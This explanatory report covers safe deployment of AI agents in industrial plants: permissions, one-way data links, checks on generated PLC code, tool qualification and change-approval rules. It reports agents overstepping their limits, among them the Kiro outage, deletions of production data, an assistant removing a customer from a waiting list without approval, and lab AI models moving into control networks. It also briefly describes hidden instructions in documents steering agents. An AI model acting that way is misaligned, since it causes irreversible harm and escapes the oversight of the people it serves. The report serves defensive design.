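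The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* explains how the two versions of events can both be true. Kiro, the coding agent, normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. "Act after approval" would have prevented the outage if software had enforced it for the agent's own account. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

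Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage. But Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people in ways that matter here. They act faster, their actions follow less directly from what someone asked for, and after an error they tend to keep going when a person would stop and ask for help. A permission safe enough for a careful engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent working on that engineer's behalf.

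A smaller case from August 2026 caused damage that nobody could simply undo by restoring a backup. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse this. Requiring approval for each change would have revealed the removal, provided that the screen showed the effect on the other customer.

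### Whose permissions does the assistant use?

The quickest way to connect an assistant is to let it log in as the person using it. It then has all of that person's permissions, which for a controls engineer can include loading programs onto PLCs. The log also records the assistant's actions under the engineer's name, so an investigator cannot tell them from the engineer's own.

Giving the assistant a single powerful account causes a different problem. An apprentice who is not allowed to release work orders could ask the assistant to do it. Security specialists call this a confused deputy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, presents it as one of the main dangers. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and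 also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to do so, although the person asking does not.

An organisation can avoid both problems by giving the assistant its own account and requiring both sets of rights for every call:

permitted calls = A ∩ U

where A is the set of calls the assistant's account may make and U is the set the user may make. If the assistant can search manuals and draft work orders, an engineer who can also load PLC programs gets only those two functions through it. An apprentice who may search but not draft gets only the search. When an agent runs overnight on a schedule, there is no user, so someone has to own the job and define U for it in advance.

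The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have unique cryptographic keys, and they prefer credentials that expire when the job ends. They also advise checking permission at every call, because a technician's authorisation that is checked only at start-up can lapse while the agent is still working under it. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions. CISA and its partners similarly ask for AI to have a logged identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

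The gateway should hold the keys and add them to a call after the model has written it, so the model never receives a key that it could repeat in an answer or use elsewhere. An agent that can read files also needs to run on a computer that stores no other passwords, as the Railway case shows.

### Limits on values, time and money

A model can choose the right tool and still do harm by giving it incorrect arguments. For parts ordering, the gateway can restrict orders to part numbers on the machine's approved list, quantities from 1 to 10, known suppliers and totals up to €500. Software can fill in the delivery address, so the model doesn't need to supply it. These limits would stop an order for 100 seals but not an order for four when the job needs two. The gateway also needs a daily spending limit, because 20 orders of €400 would each pass the single-order limit but cost €8,000 in total.

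Limits on tool access work only when the tools are narrow. A tool called "run_database_command" takes one argument, which may contain a harmless query or a command to delete everything. The organisation should replace it with several small tools, such as "get_bearing_temperature", that take arguments software can check.

Long runs need their own limit because errors accumulate. If each call has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a run of 50 calls has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A cap on calls, minutes and spending ends a run that has gone wrong and keeps an agent stuck in a loop from flooding a server with requests. A run that reaches the cap should leave its unfinished work as a draft, because a partly completed change can be worse than no change.

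A test copy needs to be separated from the live system as well as named differently. If both accept the same password, or if the agent's computer can reach both, one wrong address in a call can change the live system.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It is the last safeguard for records and files, but in a plant it covers only the data. After the deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions ordered by software. A maintenance system can also make deletions reversible by keeping the previous version of every record and marking deleted ones as hidden. Staff should practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may not work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work, leaving a show unable to air.

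Text hidden in a document or tool result can lead the model to propose a harmful call. The permission checks and limits above still apply to that call. An agent that reads suppliers' documents should also have no write access. If a second agent acts on what the first one found, it should receive a fixed form with checked fields instead of free text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar separation between agents that read and agents that act, with filters on inputs and checks on what tools return. A person should also approve any message that leaves the organisation, since even a read-only assistant can leak data if it has a way to send it.

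### Sending data out of the plant

Sensor history is useful to an assistant, but CISA and its partners advise against letting the assistant log in to the plant network to get it, even though that would be the simplest method. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent inbound access. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that keeps an audit record.

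For a pump's bearing temperature, the path could look like this:

sensor → PLC → historian → export server ⇒ staging server → copy on the business network → assistant

The sensor's reading goes to the PLC, and the plant's historian stores it. Every five minutes, an export server inside the plant network sends an agreed set of readings across the one-way link, marked by the double arrow. The staging server checks the format, records what has passed and sends the data to a database on the business network. The assistant queries that database and has no address, password or network route for anything to the left of the double arrow.

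The strongest one-way link is a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. A firewall that allows only outgoing connections is cheaper, but it depends on correct settings and still lets replies through.

There are also security reasons for this separation, apart from the assistant's own errors. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen went from a breached outer network to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and that they moved physical equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) covers an August advisory in which US agencies warn that attackers are already using AI against Siemens controllers exposed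 to outside networks. A standing connection for an assistant would give such attackers another way in.

The copy is always slightly out of date. If data is exported every five minutes, a reading may be six or seven minutes old when the assistant shows it. That delay hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but it means the assistant can't be used to check whether a vessel is under pressure now. The screen should show when the sensor took each reading. If the export fails, the database will keep returning the last value it received, so software should also warn when new data stops arriving.

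A copy of the control program can leave the plant along the same path, but the finished program returns through the plant's existing controlled entry point. After review and management of change, an engineer logs in there with a personal account and loads the program. The one-way link cannot detect an error in that program, so the code still needs its own checks.

A plant can undo this arrangement by accident when it adds new equipment. CISA and its partners note that some plant devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise buyers to ask whether the product works on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over turning the AI features on and off.

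### Has an agent damaged a working plant?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent damaging a working plant or factory through its own mistake. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the closest case, a laboratory accident in which security researchers using an AI model destroyed industrial control hardware.

This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few plants have used them. Verdantix's *ChatGPT And GenAI Started It, Agentic AI Kept It Going* cites McKinsey research that found 4 percent of manufacturing firms trying out agents and 1 percent scaling them up. Companies also have little reason to publish near misses. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in other business systems where agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software and has an interest in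 a high number, but the cases at Replit and Railway show that such accidents do happen.

Software accidents probably understate what a similar mistake could do in a plant. Replit's user and Railway's customer both got their data back.

### Connecting models to engineering software

Agents can now connect directly to the software in which engineers write control programs. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. PhysicalMCP's *MCP Servers for Industrial Manufacturing* (2026) explains that a server lists the tools it offers, the AI application calls them, and the server returns structured results. Some industrial servers only read machine data, while others can also write setpoints, which are a controller's target values. MCP standardises how the AI application communicates with the tools, but the organisation still has to choose which tools the server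 offers.

Some servers fit easily within the read grade. The OPC Foundation maintains OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. Its *Updates to Online Reference for Humans and AI* (2026) announces an MCP server that agents can use to look up the foundation's specifications. The foundation is also converting more than 430 descriptions of industrial data into formats that suit retrieval and MCP (OPC Foundation, 2026). The server and the converted descriptions could help an agent identify which of a machine's values is the oil pressure, but they don't give it permission to change that value.

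Other connections give models access to the engineering project. CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* describes an MCP server that lets a model read and generate code in the company's PLC programming software. Siemens has built the Eigen Engineering Agent for its programming software, TIA Portal. Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) reports that the agent went on general sale on 20 April 2026, after a pilot with over 100 customers. Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering* describes how it carries out whole engineering tasks and then presents the results for a person to approve.

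Independent developers also offer connectors for TIA Portal. *T-IA Connect (Siemens TIA Portal)*, by feelautom, lists more than 120 tools, including tools that compile, simulate and download programs. In PLC work, "download" means loading the program onto the controller, so a buyer who enables every tool grants the access prohibited in the table. The product description, *T-IA Connect*, also mentions a lock on critical functions that write or delete. A buyer should find out whether that lock covers downloading.

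A second connector, *TiaCommander*, has 19 tools that cover 230 actions, including deployment. Each tool covers about 12 actions on average, so a list of permitted tool names may be too coarse. The gateway also has to check which action a call requests.

An agent's access depends on the computer it runs on as well as the tools it is given. Engineers often run programming software on a laptop that they also plug into the plant network. An agent on that laptop may be able to reach a live controller with a single tool call, even if everyone thinks of it as a drafting aid. It is safer to run the agent on a separate machine that has the project copy and a simulator but no network connection to the plant.

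### The price of withholding access

These restrictions take time. A planner who spends one minute on each of 60 drafted work orders a day loses an hour. Manual transfer also causes errors. Siemens points out that engineers retype device lists from electrical drawings into the control project, which causes mistakes and delays. Those mistakes would continue if the assistant had no write access at all.

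Draft access provides most of the benefit. The Siemens agent can read the electrical files and add the devices to a copy of the project, so no one has to retype them. An engineer then loads the finished program in a few minutes, far less time than the plant already spends reviewing the change. Letting the agent load the program would save only those minutes and would remove the last chance for a person to see what is about to happen to the machine.

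The pressure to let an agent change control code is strongest when a production line stops at three in the morning and no controls engineer is on site. An agent might find and load a fix within minutes, and an hour of lost production can be expensive. But tired staff in a hurry are less likely to check new code properly, and an error could injure the people restarting the line, who may be standing beside it. A plant can prepare by keeping the last proven program ready for the on-call technician to reload, and by arranging for an engineer to join remotely through the controlled entry point.

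Requiring approval for every call is excessive when the actions are small and staff can easily undo them. People who receive constant requests learn to click without reading. A stores manager could approve a narrow class of calls in advance, such as reserving in-stock filters worth up to €20, and review the list each week. Staff can cancel any reservation that is wrong.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this gradual expansion of access, starting with low-risk tasks. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would exclude even copies of control programs. That seems too strict for a copy on a separate machine, where a mistake wastes some of an engineer's time, but it is reasonable for anything that can reach the controller, because the agent's reliability there is unknown and the people near the equipment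 it controls bear the risk.

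## Checking generated control code before a person reviews it

Software can check a generated PLC program before an engineer reads it. It can reject code that doesn't compile, and for some programs it can prove that a dangerous output never occurs. Each check covers only some kinds of error, so a program can pass several checks and still damage a pump.

### What a PLC does in each scan

A PLC continuously repeats a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, it reads its inputs, such as switches and sensors, runs the program once, and sets its outputs, which drive motors, valves and lamps. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds, the program runs 100 times a second. Many variables keep their values from one scan to the next, so the outputs depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current inputs.

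A wrong PLC output can move a machine before anyone notices. The output may last a fraction of a second and appear only after a particular sequence of events, whereas a wrong total in a spreadsheet stays on the screen until someone corrects it.

Chen and colleagues describe a short-lived error in a program written by GPT-4o. The program had to move values along a row of four outputs, with a new value entering at the first position. GPT-4o wrote the four assignments in the reverse of the correct order. The program copied the new value into the first position, then the first position into the second, and so on, so the new value filled the whole row at once. The outputs were 0000 when they should have been 0111. Two scans later, a reset cleared the row and the outputs were correct again.

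### A pump that must never run dry

Suppose the requirement is that a pump must never run when the tank level is low. An assistant might write this program in Structured Text:

```
PROGRAM Main
VAR_INPUT
    Start    : BOOL;
    Stop     : BOOL;
    LevelLow : BOOL;
END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
    Pump : BOOL;
END_VAR

IF Start AND NOT LevelLow THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Stop THEN
    Pump := FALSE;
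END_IF;
END_PROGRAM
```

Each variable is either true or false, and the sign := gives a variable a new value. The program checks the level only when someone presses Start.

The code compiles and passes a normal simulation. The tester fills the tank and presses Start, and the pump runs until the tester presses Stop. When the tester presses Start again with the tank empty, the pump stays off.

A model checker is a program that searches the states another program can reach for one that breaks a stated property. Here the property is that at the end of every scan, if the level is low, the pump is off. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this is

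G (LevelLow → ¬Pump)

where G means "at the end of every scan", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The three inputs have eight possible combinations and the stored pump value has two, so there are only 16 cases to examine. The checker returns a sequence that breaks the property:

| Scan | Start | Stop | LevelLow | Pump at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | true |
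| 2 | false | false | true | true |

The pump starts with enough water and keeps running after the level has dropped. Replacing both IF blocks with one line corrects this:

```
Pump := (Pump OR Start) AND NOT Stop AND NOT LevelLow;
```

This line turns the pump off in any scan where the level is low, whatever the pump was doing before. Because that holds for one scan from any starting state, it holds for every scan. Some model checkers use this kind of argument, called induction, to prove a property for runs of any length. Others search only up to a fixed number of scans, which would be enough to find this error but not to prove that it can never occur.

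A program that never starts the pump would also satisfy the property. The engineer therefore needs a second one, which says that the pump runs when someone presses Start, nobody presses Stop and the level is not low:

G ((Start ∧ ¬Stop ∧ ¬LevelLow) → Pump)

where ∧ means "and". The corrected program satisfies both properties.

The proof covers the variable LevelLow, which may not match the actual water level in the tank. If the wire from the level switch breaks and the input then reads false, the pump will run dry even with the corrected program. Engineers normally wire such a switch so that a broken wire reads as "low", but a model checker cannot verify the wiring.

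### From the requirement to spare hardware

It makes sense to run quick checks first, since there is no point in simulating a program that doesn't compile. The table gives a reasonable order for the checks.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Vague or contradictory conditions, if someone looks for them | Hazards nobody has thought of |
| Generation | Missing or renamed inputs and outputs, if software enforces a fixed form | Nearly everything else |
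| Compilation in the vendor's software | Wrong syntax, wrong data types, unknown functions | Wrong behaviour, as in the pump program |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Outputs that the program never sets, endless loops, two places that write to one output | Tidy code with the wrong logic |
| Model checking | Input sequences that break a stated property, if the tool supports the code | Properties nobody stated, faulty wiring |
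| Simulation | Wrong outputs in the scenarios that the tester runs | Other scenarios, and plant behaviour missing from the simulator |
| Test on a spare controller | Differences in real timing, firmware and input addresses | Wiring and wear in the actual plant |

The requirement has to cover details that an experienced engineer might take for granted. For the pump, these include whether it restarts automatically when the water returns and what it does if the level sensor fails. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated refinery case. Low flow called for a setpoint of 500, a failed flow transmitter called for 2,500, and the transmitter fault had priority if both occurred. One generated program compiled but let the low-flow value overwrite the fault value when both conditions were present. A program from the researchers' own system used 2,500 for both conditions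 until a low-flow test exposed the mistake.

Generated code should be compiled in the vendor's own software, because manufacturers use different dialects of Structured Text. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoPLC* that MATIEC, a widely used open-source compiler, sometimes rejected correct code, and its error messages then led the model to change that code. The dialect also affects how well models write code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet working alone produced code that compiled for 58 percent of tasks in the CODESYS dialect, but for only 15 percent of tasks from a Siemens library.

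Static analysis can reject code that a compiler accepts, such as a program that declares a ready-made function block like a timer but never calls it. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) used a check for this when selecting training examples in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*. However, static checks are a poor guide to how a program behaves. Tu and colleagues scored programs on whether their text contained expected calls and constants. With GPT-5.5, their system scored lowest of four methods on this text check but highest when the programs were run. The safety scores in the benchmark of 21 prompting techniques have a similar weakness.

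Engineers can use a model checker without writing temporal logic. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes PLCverif, an open-source tool from the physics laboratory CERN that has been in production use since 2019. It reads Siemens code and provides sentence patterns that engineers complete with their own conditions. Larger programs are harder to check because each added variable can multiply the number of states. Adding one 16-bit counter to the pump program could turn its 16 cases into more than a million.

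Timers are a more common obstacle. Waves in the tank could make the level switch flicker, so an engineer might let the pump run until the level has been low for two seconds. The property then involves time. When Tu and colleagues applied PLCverif to generated programs, it gave inconclusive results for all 174 properties of the 32 programs that used a common type of timer. *ESBMC-Arduino* describes another tool, ESBMC-PLC+, which models timers and counters scan by scan. An organisation should try its model checker on its own timer code before relying on it, and should never count an inconclusive result as a pass.

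In simulation, the tester has to compare outputs after every scan. Chen and colleagues examined 157 cases in which generated code ran but behaved wrongly. Looking only at the last scan of each run would have missed 98 of them. Checking every fifth scan, as well as the first and last, would have missed 34. The largest group of errors involved updating outputs incorrectly (43 cases), while 25 cases involved timers or the order of calls.

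The scenarios also need to include faults. In one version of Tu and colleagues' system, 7.1 percent of all output checks found wrong values during normal operation, and 17.3 percent found wrong values when a measurement went outside its limits. The second figure may be higher because there were more out-of-limit scenarios, but a tester who ran only normal operation would have missed all the out-of-limit errors. The researchers did not score alarm and fault outputs, which a plant would also need to test.

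A spare controller, disconnected from the plant, can reveal errors that depend on physical equipment. An engineer who reviewed Yang and colleagues' code objected to an interlock meant to stop a motor from being driven forwards and backwards at once. The interlock relied on the state of the buttons, which does not show whether a relay has opened, because relays take time to switch. A simulator in which relays switch instantly would miss this error. In a similar test, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, loaded generated programs onto an industrial control station connected to a simulated process. The four tasks included starting and stopping a motor and monitoring temperature and pressure.

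If anyone changes the program during these steps, the earlier results no longer apply. The system built by Tu and colleagues discards all previous results after an edit. Before delivery, it also compares the file's digital fingerprint with that of the last version that compiled. A plant can do the same with ordinary software. It can also give the reviewer the requirement, the exact file, the test results and a list of anything inconclusive.

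### Compilation rates and correct behaviour

Researchers have built some of these checks into the generation process, so that the model receives the error messages and can repair the code. An early example, *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), combined a compiler and a model checker with optional help from an engineer. It raised the rate of successful generation from 47 to 72 percent, and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

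Liu and colleagues argued that LLM4PLC checked the design rather than the finished code. A language model writes the version that the checker examines, so a proof may hold for that version but not for the program that reaches the PLC. Agents4PLC instead used PLCverif to translate the code itself. When Liu and colleagues ran LLM4PLC without an engineer, it passed at most 2 of 16 easy tasks, which suggests that the engineer's help mattered a great deal.

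Yang and colleagues worked mainly on compilation. Their system, AutoPLC, finds similar programs and the vendor's own functions, writes the code, and sends errors from the vendor's software back to the model for up to three rounds. It took 52 seconds and cost $0.13 per task. The assistant built by Kersting and colleagues with Mitsubishi Electric integrates the compiler into the chat window, where the engineer sees the program with its compilation report. The software makes up to three attempts to get a program to compile. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a successor that also uses information about the particular plant and leaves the engineer in control of each step with physical effects.

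Two systems from 2026 also run the code. Tu and colleagues' system loads a test copy, forces inputs and reads the outputs. Chen and colleagues' CycleGen writes five versions, repairs those that do not compile, and selects one using tests the model wrote beforehand.

| Work | Tasks | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 23 | 100% | 43% passed model checking |
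| Yang and colleagues | 914 | 91–93% | 35 of 71 tested programs passed every test |
| Kersting and colleagues, with GPT-5 | 100 | 87% | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, CycleGen, average of eight models | 301 | 94.9% | 83.3% matched a reference program after every scan |
| Tu and colleagues, separate blocks, average of seven models | 117 | 99.2% | 72.6% passed model checking |
| Tu and colleagues, sections of a plant project, average of seven models | 65 | 89.4% | Average score of 52.2 out of 100 against reference outputs |

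The rows use different tasks and standards, so they can't be used to rank the systems. However, they show that a high compilation rate is weak evidence that the programs work. Yang and colleagues tested 71 programs that had compiled, and about half failed at least one test. With GPT-5.5, the code for every plant section in Tu and colleagues' test compiled, but the average score for behaviour was 65.4.

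Tu and colleagues, following Liu and colleagues, counted a program as passing model checking if it satisfied at least 80 percent of its properties. A program with five properties could therefore pass even if it violated the one that keeps the pump from running dry. A plant should require every safety-related property to hold.

Published comparisons can also mix up different measures. Yang and colleagues list success rates of 61 percent for Agents4PLC and 78 percent for their own system on the same 23 tasks. The 61 percent corresponds to the 14 of the 23 programs that the model checker could process, and at most 10 of those passed.

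An organisation that chose a model by its compilation rate could easily choose the wrong one. In Kersting and colleagues' test, code from a small model trained on Mitsubishi code compiled 86 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4.1. But users preferred GPT-4.1, and the small model often wrote incoherent logic or applied functions incorrectly. The researchers warn that "not all code that was compiled was reasonable".

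Program length has a large effect on whether generated code is correct. Without CycleGen, the eight models in Chen and colleagues' test wrote correct code for 87 percent of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but for only 49 percent of those with more than 80. Asking for small blocks of code should therefore help, although someone then has to connect them. In one version of Tu and colleagues' system, nearly all the programs ran, but 18 percent of the checks on plant sections found missing outputs.

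Adding checks to the generation process improves the code. Tu and colleagues added them one at a time with one model and measured the behaviour score on plant sections. The score rose from 23.1 for generation alone to 30.3 with a review against the requirement, 43.7 when compilation was added, and 54.1 when tests on running code were added. Those tests roughly doubled the number of requests to the model.

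The final result still needs a separate test because the system can misjudge whether a program is correct. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with the older GPT-4o and ran it on their own tasks. It accepted 75 programs as finished, but 6 of them behaved wrongly. It also rejected 42 correct programs.

Tu and colleagues report that such assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45 percent in projects at their companies. The figure comes from internal project reports, not a controlled comparison, but a large saving is plausible for work that normally takes about a person-month.

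### When the code and its test share a mistake

Suppose the model reads "must never run when the level is low" as "must never start when the level is low". It writes the faulty pump program, a test that presses Start with an empty tank, and this property:

G ((¬Pump ∧ X LevelLow) → X ¬Pump)

Here X means "in the next scan". The property says that if the pump is off and the level is low in the next scan, the pump stays off. The faulty program satisfies this property, so the model checker's proof is correct, but the property is the wrong requirement. The pump still runs dry even though the program passes all the automatic checks.

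Several of these systems allow this kind of error. Agents4PLC has a language model write the properties if the user supplies none. In Tu and colleagues' system, the agent derives the test scenarios and expected results from the same requirement it used for the code, and the researchers acknowledge that the code and the tests can contain the same misreading.

Chen and colleagues had the model write its tests in a separate session before it wrote any code. This stops the model from fitting the tests to a particular program, but it can still misread the requirement both times. In a pilot with 24 tasks, they ran 138 test sets against correct reference programs, and only 75 accepted the correct program in full. When the researchers planted small errors in the programs, the test sets that had accepted the original caught 73 percent of the errors. In the main experiment, using the model's own tests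 to choose among the repaired programs raised the share that behaved correctly by 1.6 percentage points. Writing five versions and taking the first that passed the initial compiler check had added 5.3 points.

A short calculation shows why shared mistakes matter. If the model misreads a share m of requirements, tests repeat the misreading in a share s of those cases, and otherwise detect it with probability d, then

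undetected errors = m × (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

If m is 5 percent and d is 80 percent, fully independent tests leave an undetected misreading in 1 percent of programs. If the tests repeat half of the misreadings, that share rises to 3 percent, and writing more tests from the same misreading would not reduce it.

To make the tests more independent, a person who understands the hazard should write the critical properties before seeing the code. Someone else, or at least a different model, should write the tests from the original requirement, and these tests should not be given to the model that writes the code. A different model helps less than a different person who knows the plant, because two models may have learned the same programming patterns.

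People also write faulty properties. Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit the Agents4PLC tasks before using them, and the engineers found faulty properties in 43 of 117 tasks. The faults included wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of any program. An engineer can find many such faults by running the checks on a deliberately faulty program. If the faulty pump program passes, the property needs rewriting.

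### Does the code generator need qualification?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides offline software tools into three classes according to whether they can introduce errors into a program or fail to find them. A T1 tool produces nothing that contributes to the running program, and UL's *IEC 61508 Why tool qualification* (2024) gives a text editor as an example. A T2 tool, such as a model checker, tests or verifies the program, so it can miss an error but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that becomes part of the program. On a plain reading, a language model that drafts code for a safety function is a T3 tool, the class for which the standard requires the most evidence.

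These classes matter only if the code performs a safety function. Stopping a pump that could overheat and ignite vapour would count as one, but stopping a water pump to save its bearings may not. Engineers normally keep safety functions separate from ordinary control code. According to GIT SICHERHEIT's *Creation of Safety-Related Application Software*, most safety controllers support only a limited programming language without loops or jumps, and a program in an unrestricted language must follow the much more extensive processes of IEC 61508. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 54 of the 301 tasks involve loops, so results on general Structured Text may not carry over to safety controllers.

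Aviation qualifies software tools under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists both documents. DO-330 has five qualification levels, and the strictest, level 1, applies to a tool that could insert an error into the most critical software. A tool that can only miss errors may need just level 5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification software, explains that a tool that automates DO-178C verification needs qualification if nobody plans to review its output by hand. DO-330 says that other industries may use it, as LDRA's *DO-330* points out.

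Language models are hard to qualify under this scheme. To qualify a tool, users need a description of what it should do and tests showing that it does so. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a well-known model checker, lists what DO-330 would require even for that tool: documented behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for handling faults, and control over which version people use. Unlike a compiler, which should give the same result for the same program every time, a language model may write different programs from the same requirement, and making its output repeatable would not make it correct. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that standards require a new qualification for each version of a tool, which is slow and expensive when suppliers often replace their models.

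Specialists disagree about whether generated code can be used in safety functions at all. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2025) says that code developed by a language model cannot satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or the car industry's ISO 26262. Ladkin points to more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508 alone, and expects nobody to believe a model's claim to have met them. Analog Devices' *Desirable properties of software* raises a related doubt, because the standard expects developers to build up evidence of quality throughout their work, so a single verification at the end is not enough.

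Others think the existing rules can accommodate AI. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, from a company that sells tool qualification, argues that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 already provide a method. Under ISO 26262, a team can leave a tool unqualified if it checks everything the tool produces, and can qualify the checking tools instead. NVIDIA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) goes further and presents an AI reviewer of software requirements as a tool classified under ISO 26262. Thomas and Wagner's *Culture Clashes* (2026) takes a middle position. It finds that language models offer substantial benefits in safety-critical engineering but pose a significant risk without safeguards, and it warns against both rejecting them without good reason and relying on them too much.

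Neither Ladkin nor Validas would accept a program on the strength of the model's own output, but they disagree about whether people can supply the missing evidence afterwards. For ordinary control code, people probably can, by putting generated programs through the same checks as any other code. The checking tools should be conventional ones with repeatable results. Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* describes a static analyser that has no AI in its core for this reason, so that it can still be qualified.

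The case for using a language model for safety functions is weak even if the evidence can be obtained. Germinario, Fernández and Blanco explain in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards* that a safety system's specification should define the program's logic unambiguously, so that coding becomes a translation. A conventional generator can do that translation the same way every time. Most of the difficult work is in writing the specification, so using a language model to draft the code would save little of that work and add a tool that is very hard to qualify.

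## Setting up human approval of instructions and code

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The firm had told FDA investigators that it used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and the master records that staff follow when they make a batch. In the letter, *Warning Letter Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), the FDA found that the firm had not properly reviewed these documents. Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which demonstrates that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

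FDA applied an old rule, section 211.22(c) in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, which makes a drug manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects the drug's quality. The same regulations require written procedures for maintaining production equipment, so they also matter to a drug factory that sets up an AI maintenance assistant.

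Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI to help it comply, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends. Taken literally, this requirement covers every answer an agent gives. FDA's examples are procedures and specifications, so a plausible narrower reading is that it covers only what the firm intends to put into use.

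Some specialists think AI had little to do with the case. Nichols (2026) argues in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech* that the firm had no working quality unit to handle the AI's output, so even a perfect agent would have led to the same result. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software, but the warning letter supports much of this argument. Investigators found insects and filth in the building, and the firm released products without testing them for microorganisms. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) similarly thinks that FDA objects to the missing review, not to drafting with AI. The lawyer also thinks nobody at the firm knew enough to see that the AI was wrong.

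AI probably did make one thing worse by giving a firm without this knowledge documents that looked like a quality system. A reviewer who reads only those documents may correct their errors without noticing that a validation plan is missing. The reviewer therefore needs a list of what should exist, written by someone who knows the rules.

### Who must approve a new or changed instruction

Aviation, process plants and nuclear power all require control over changes to instructions, but they differ in how closely the law specifies the approver.

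In aircraft maintenance, the EU's Part-145 rules let an organisation modify a maintenance instruction only through a procedure in its exposition. The rule doesn't specify the approver's job title, so the organisation has to state in the exposition who approves the change. If a generated work card copies the approved data exactly, it is a transcription, and someone has to check its accuracy. If it changes the method, even by merging two steps, it has to go through the procedure for modified instructions before anyone uses it.

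US process plants that hold large quantities of listed chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, must follow 29 CFR 1910.119. Paragraph (l), as eCFR publishes it, requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The only exception is for "replacements in kind", such as swapping a valve for an equivalent one. Before any change, the plant has to address five points:

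1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any modifications to operating procedures
4. how long the change will be needed
5. who has to authorise it

The rule leaves the fifth point to the employer. A plant could let a maintenance engineer authorise a reworded lubrication procedure but require a process-safety manager for a new interlock. Before the process restarts, the employer must also inform and train the operators and maintenance workers whose jobs the change affects.

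A generated draft is part of the proposal at this stage, before anyone has authorised it. The assistant can gather drawings for the first point and draft new wording for the third. It should not write the assessment of safety and health, because readers could mistake a fluent paragraph under that heading for an assessment someone has actually carried out.

Nuclear plants have the most detailed rules of the three. CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* reproduces Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which covers activities that affect safety-related equipment. Authorised personnel must review instructions, procedures and drawings for adequacy and approve them for release. The organisations that approved the original must also approve any later change, unless the plant's operator has designated another. Someone other than the designer must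 check each design, though both may belong to the same organisation. Quality staff also need enough independence from cost and schedule to raise safety problems.

These rules may loosen for some plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it proposed in July 2026 to let plants opt for a different quality standard. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes a streamlined version of the appendix. The proposal was apparently not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described another rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the same presidential order.

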